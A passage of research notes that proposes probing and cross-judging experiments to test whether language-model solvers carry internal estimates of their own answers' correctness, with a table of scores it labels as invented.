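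**Probes can test for a success estimate after controlling for difficulty.** The simplest control is to use many attempts at the same problem, about half of them right. Difficulty is then the same for every attempt, so a probe that separates right attempts from wrong ones must be using something else. That might be an error any reader could see in the text, so the probe would also have to beat one on another model given the same attempts. This test could miss an estimate that the probe is too simple to read. It would also miss an estimate based only on which kinds of problem the solver tends to fail, because that doesn't vary between attempts at one problem. Even if the probe succeeded, it would need to be followed by a steering experiment.

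**Comparing a solver's judgments of its own and others' answers.** Two solvers, A and B, would each judge unlabeled answers from both. The two sets of answers would have similar lengths and the same share of correct answers. The table gives invented scores for how often each solver judges correctly.

| | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by A | 75% | 70% |
| Judged by B | 68% | 73% |

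A scores 5 points higher judging its own answers than B's, while B scores 5 points lower judging A's answers than its own. The difference between these two gaps is 10 points. It can't come from one solver being the better judge or one set of answers being easier to judge, since either would affect both gaps equally. The solvers seem to have specific information about their own work. A difference of zero would be harder to interpret, because a solver may have information about its own weak points but also share the blind spots that produced its errors, and the two effects could cancel out.
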